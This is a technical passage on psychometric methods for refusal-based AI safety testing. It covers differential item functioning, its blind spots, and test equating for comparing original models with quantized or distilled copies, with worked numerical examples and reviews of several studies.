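Removing requests could be very misleading in the version of the running example where all 60 newly answered requests are among 200 about chemical weapons. An evaluator who removed those 200 as "biased" would be left with 800 requests, of which the copy refuses 55 more than the original. The copy would seem stricter by 6.9 percentage points, even though it answers 60 chemical weapons requests that the original refused.

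Purification removes a flagged request only from the matching score, and the evaluator still reports how both groups responded to it. Zheng and Yang give a similar warning about capability tests. They used the questions with little DIF to check how stable the rankings were, but they say that low DIF doesn't make those questions a better test or justify removing the others.

Some flagged items should be removed or repaired. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing questions that shift between languages, which is reasonable if the translation has changed the question. A refusal to help someone warm up a car should not count as a sign of safety. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model rated 45 of their 315 supposedly harmful requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the requester's own credit card.

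When originals and variants handle a request differently, the evaluator should read the replies before deciding whether to keep the item. If the judge has labelled the variants' gibberish as refusals, the evaluator should relabel the replies from both groups. If distilled variants pass a copyright item only because they never memorised the book, the evaluator should score that item separately. If the variants do give more help with a nerve agent, the item should stay, and the developer has a safety problem to fix.

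It can also be hard to tell whether a group of flagged requests has DIF or measures a separate trait, as in Stewart and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Estimating a separate ability for each type of request improves the scale but not the model's safety. If an evaluator matches originals and copies on their refusals of chemical weapons requests alone, a loss of refusals spread evenly across those requests will no longer show up as DIF, even though the copies still answer requests that the originals refuse.

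### What matching can hide

The most serious limit is that DIF analysis can't detect a uniform fall in safety. Suppose compression makes every copy less strict by the same amount on every request. Each copy's overall score falls, so the evaluator compares it with originals that have the same lower score, and these respond to each request just as the copy does. No request shows DIF, even though every copy is less safe than before. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem of the method, because no score from within the test can reveal a bias that affects the whole test.

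This problem can arise even when fewer than half of the requests are affected. Zhang and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew which requests had DIF, and checked how often their method wrongly chose these as anchors. When 10% of the requests had become harder, only 0.5% of the anchors were wrongly chosen. This rose to 34% when 40% of the requests had become harder, and to 60% when half had, which is worse than choosing at random. An evaluator should therefore report the net difference on the whole test alongside any DIF results. A large net difference when no DIF is detected suggests a general loss of strictness.

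A long test will also produce false flags. With 1,000 requests and no DIF anywhere, about 50 would be flagged at the 5% level. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be false. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more real DIF.

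Dhar and colleagues used a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and counts every item up to that point as significant. The nerve agent request has a p-value of about 0.02. On a test of 1,000 requests, it would count as significant only if roughly 390 requests had p-values at least that low. An evaluator who suspects a particular kind of request can make the correction much less strict by naming that kind in advance and testing only those items.

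Large enough samples are harder to get for models than for schoolchildren. For its national tests, NCES uses a guideline of 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. Zheng and Yang had up to 5,000 models per benchmark, but after they limited each account to one model per family, between 204 and 673 remained for the rankings. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, which came from only 16 models run with different sampling settings. An analysis of the 16 alone gave similar results, but they came from five companies and are still a narrow sample.

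If many of the 60 originals in the nerve agent example are closely related, the standard error of 0.97 is too small. But the usual formula also treats the groups as unrelated even though each copy is paired with its original, which tends to overstate the uncertainty. An evaluator could correct for both problems by resampling whole families of related originals, keeping each original with its copy.

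Most developers have only one original and one variant, which is too few to form bands. They can instead send each request to both models many times, at a temperature above zero, and compare the refusals. Suppose the original refuses the nerve agent story 48 times out of 50 and the copy refuses it 35 times. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1,000 tries. If the copy's refusal rate fell by only half a percentage point across the whole test, the 26-point drop on this request needs attention.

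This comparison doesn't test for DIF, because it doesn't match the models on strictness, and it can't show whether other copies made by the same method would have the same weakness. The developer should also try new requests of the same kind. For deciding whether to release that one copy, the comparison is probably more useful than a study of 60 other copies.

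## Test equating: comparing scores from different tests

Developers sometimes run different safety tests on an original model and its variant. Suppose the original refused 67% of the harmful requests on an old test. Those requests then leaked into public training data, so the developer wrote new ones, and the variant refused 71% of them. The variant looks stricter, but the new requests may be easier to refuse.

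Exam boards need to compare scores from different editions of the same exam. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) explains that boards change the questions so that later test-takers don't benefit from knowing the earlier ones. The editions, called *forms*, follow the same plan, but some turn out harder than others. *Equating* converts scores on one form to the scale of another to remove the difference in difficulty.

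Equating corrects only for differences between tests, so if the variant really is less strict than the original, it should still have a lower score after the conversion.

### Converting a score

The evaluator needs some models that have taken both tests. Suppose a panel of 40 models refuses 62% of the old requests on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 70% of the new ones, with a standard deviation of 8. *Linear equating* matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the mean:

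new score = 70 + (8/10) × (old score − 62)

The original's 67 is half a standard deviation above the old mean, so it corresponds to 70 + 0.8 × 5 = 74 on the new test. The variant's 71 is therefore 3 points below the original's equated score, although it is 4 points above the original's raw score.

Linear equating can give impossible scores at the extremes. In this example, a perfect 100 on the old test converts to 100.4 on the new one. *Equipercentile equating* avoids this by matching ranks. If 67 is higher than 70% of the panel's scores on the old test, it converts to the score that is higher than 70% of the panel's scores on the new test. This method suits safety tests on which many models score close to 100%, but it needs many models. In a panel of 40, each model accounts for 2.5% of the ranking, so one unusual model can distort the conversion. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses,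 2025) reports a long-standing recommendation to use linear equating when the two score distributions have similar shapes.

### When a conversion counts as equating

Anyone can put two means and two standard deviations into the formula, even if one test measures refusals and the other measures algebra. The converted scores are interchangeable only if the tests meet certain requirements. Moses lists six:

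- **Same construct.** Both tests measure the same thing.
- **Same conditions.** For models, this means the same system prompt, sampling settings and judge.
- **Equal and high reliability.** Chance affects both scores equally, and not by much.
- **Equity.** At any level of the trait, it makes no difference to a test-taker which test they take. Frederic Lord defined this requirement in 1980.
- **Population invariance.** The conversion is the same whichever group of test-takers the evaluator uses to calculate it.
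- **Symmetry.** Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.

Reliability affects equity. If one refusal test has 20 requests and the other has 1,000, a lax model that needs 90% to pass has a better chance on the short one, even if the tests' average scores have been matched. This is because chance affects scores more on a shorter test.

Ordinary prediction can't be used to equate tests because it isn't symmetric. If the panel's scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.9, the best prediction for a model that scored 67 on the old test is 70 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 73.6 on the new one. Predicting the old score from 73.6 gives about 66, not 67, because each prediction moves the score towards the average.

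Moses describes the requirements as aspirations, since real exams rarely meet them perfectly. *Linking* means connecting the scores of two tests, and equating is its strictest form. A weaker link can still put two different tests on comparable scales, but it may hold only for the group that produced it. Dorans and Holland (2000) likewise say in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* that equating functions should by definition be the same for every group, while links between tests that can't be equated may differ from group to group.

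### Who takes which test

In a **single-group** design, everyone takes both tests. People get tired or learn from the first test, but a model that starts a new conversation for each request does neither. This makes the design much easier to use with models than with people.

In a **random-groups** design, the evaluator divides the test-takers at random and gives each half a different test. Apart from chance, any difference between the halves' average scores must come from the tests. This design needs far more test-takers to reach the same precision as one in which everyone takes both tests. If 40 models all take both tests and their scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the converted 74 is about 0.6 points. If 20 of the models take each test instead, it rises to about 2.7 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the original and the variant.

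An **anchor** design includes some of the same items in both tests, so it works even if the two groups of models differ in strictness. For example, one group might have taken the old test last year and the other might take the new test now, with 50 requests appearing in both.

| | Whole test: mean (SD) | Shared requests refused, out of 50: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| First group, old test | 62 (10) | 30 (5) |
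| Second group, new test | 74 (8) | 32.5 (5) |

The original's score of 67 is half a standard deviation above the first group's mean, and the equivalent position on the shared requests is 32.5 refusals. The second group averages 32.5 on these requests and 74 on the new test, so 67 again corresponds to 74. An evaluator who ignored the shared requests and treated the groups as equally strict would have converted 67 to 78.

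Without shared items, the groups can be matched on something else, such as general ability. Vařejková and her colleagues describe doing this for exams, using school grades or scores from another test. The method assumes that people with the same grades would get the same spread of scores in either group, and their simulations show how the results become biased when that assumption fails. The assumption would probably fail for compressed models, since some of Kadadekar's copies kept their quality scores but lost many of their refusals.

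### When equating is worth the trouble

Equating adds little when the evaluator can send both models the same requests and compare their responses directly. It is useful when the old requests have leaked, the developer has replaced them, or nobody can run the original model any more. If only the judge has changed and the evaluator kept the original model's responses, it is simpler to have the new judge label those responses.

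Leaked requests can also distort the panel's scores. Suppose some of the 40 models learned in training to refuse the leaked requests, which raises the panel's average on the old test from 62 to 72. The formula then converts the original's 67 to 66, and the variant appears 5 points stricter than the original instead of 3 points less strict. The panel should contain only models whose training ended before the leak.

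A worse mistake is to equate the models themselves. Suppose 40 originals take the old test and average 70%, while their 4-bit copies take an equally difficult new test and average 64%. If the evaluator treats the originals and copies as random groups, they will attribute the gap to a harder new test and convert 64% to 70%, which hides the copies' lost refusals.

A good conversion makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the models are equivalent. If the original scores 74 and the variant 71 after conversion, the evaluator still has to decide whether 3 points is within the equivalence margin. Error in the conversion adds to the uncertainty in that difference. The evaluator also can't count churn, because the two models answered different requests.

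### How researchers have linked tests for language models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a single-group design to link parts of the same benchmark. Their system, ATLAS, gives each model a short adaptive test, so it needs the difficulty of every question on one scale. Fitting the item response model to thousands of questions at once takes too much computing, so for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they divided 5,600 questions into 50 sets and estimated each set's difficulties separately. This gave every set its own scale. The same 3,467 models had answered all the questions, so the researchers could use a linear conversion to match the average and spread of the models' abilities across the sets.

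ATLAS comes close to meeting the requirements, because its sets come from the same benchmark and the same models answered all of them. ATLAS also tested whether the estimated difficulties held for other kinds of models on ARC, a science benchmark. For randomly selected held-out models, the short test estimated accuracy on the full benchmark with an average error of about 3.3 percentage points. The error was about 4.4 points for a family of models left out of the calibration, and about the same for models released later than those in the calibration. The increase is modest, but all three errors are larger than a 2- or 3-point equivalence margin. ATLAS's five benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, not refusals, and neither the model-family check nor the release-date check compared original models with their variants.

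Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, did include refusals. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses an item response model in which every item has the same discrimination. They estimated the difficulty of 293 harmful requests by sending each one 40 times to nine models. These requests serve as anchors with fixed difficulties, and a new model's responses to some of them determine its place on the scale. If the new model is much stricter or laxer than the nine, the method generates requests that the new model handles safely about half the time, then uses the nine models to place those requests on the scale.

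The nine models include a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 72B and an 8-billion-weight Llama student distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Wang and colleagues searched for requests that each model handled safely about half the time. If the scale suits a model, it should predict a safe-response rate of about 50% on these requests. It predicted 55% for the 4-bit copy and 83% for the distilled student, the worst result of the nine. The student often failed on requests that the scale rated as easy for a model of its strictness, so the scale would make it look safer on them than it was.

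One student is weak evidence about distillation in general. Mistral Nemo, an ordinary chat model, also fitted badly, with a prediction of 71%. The student fitted well in the other three categories, which include over-refusal and resistance to flattering the user. When the researchers removed any one of the nine models, positions on the scale barely moved, although the difficulties of some anchor items shifted a lot. Wang and colleagues accept that this doesn't show the scale would hold for a completely different panel. They left two more R1 students out of the panel to avoid giving one distillation recipe too much weight. Checking how well those two fit could show whether the poor fit was specific to one model.

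Lin and Lin (2026) call their method in *Balance of Benchmarks* score equating, but it is a weaker kind of link by Moses's requirements. They collected developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with about 90% of the possible scores missing. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that gives the expected score at each level of a shared ability. These curves allow results from a hard mathematics competition and an easier set of problems to contribute to the same ranking.

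The benchmarks don't all measure the same thing, and Lin and Lin say that differences in item sets, scoring and settings remain after the conversion. When they removed 38 benchmarks with conflicting test settings, the ranking's correlation with held-out results rose from 0.794 to 0.815, though some of that gain may come from the change in the mix of benchmarks. The method is useful for ranking models when most of the scores are missing, but it can't establish that 67 on one company's refusal test is equivalent to 74 on another's.

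| Study | What it links | Same construct and conditions? | Same link for every kind of model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ATLAS) | Parts of one benchmark | Mostly | Errors grew for a new family and for later models |
| Wang and colleagues | Requests that test one kind of behaviour | Mostly | Poor fit for a distilled model and one ordinary model |
| Lin and Lin | 148 different benchmarks | No | Unlikely |

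### Refitting the link for variants

A link between two tests' scores may be wrong for quantized or distilled models if it was calculated from ordinary ones. Recalculating the link within each group can show this. *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking* (von Davier and Liu, 2006) describes the general approach, which compares each group's link with the link from all groups combined.

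Suppose the evaluator also gives both refusal tests to 40 distilled students. They average 57% on the old test and 62% on the new one, with the same standard deviations as before. For the students, 67 on the old test corresponds to 62 + 0.8 × 10 = 70 on the new one, compared with 74 for the ordinary models. If the 40 models in each group are independent and the correlation between scores on the two tests is 0.9, this 4-point gap has a standard error of about 1 point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

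Dorans and Holland summarise such gaps with a root-mean-square difference. Calculated from all 80 models together, the link converts 67 to 72.5. The ordinary models' link is 1.5 points above that and the students' link is 2.5 below, so the root-mean-square difference is

√((1.5² + 2.5²)/2) ≈ 2.1 points.

Exam researchers often treat half of a reported score point as the smallest difference that matters. By that standard, the evaluator can't use one link for both groups.

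The choice of link can decide which model looks stricter. If the variant that scored 71 is a distilled student, it is 3 points below the original by the ordinary models' link and 1 point above it by the students' link. Both results could be right, because the ordinary link estimates what the original would have scored on the new test, while the students' link estimates what the variant would have scored on the old one. For example, if the new test has more requests written as stories and students are worse at refusing those, the variant could be slightly stricter than the original on the old test and less strict on the new one.

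The evaluator should not use the students' link just because it was fitted on similar models. If students really answer more of the story requests, using their link attributes that weakness to the test and removes it from the score. The evaluator should report both comparisons and look at the story requests separately.

Refitting is practical for quantized models, because the evaluator can compress every model in the panel and run both tests again, though each compression method needs its own check. Refitting is much harder for distilled models, because few developers have 40 independent students.
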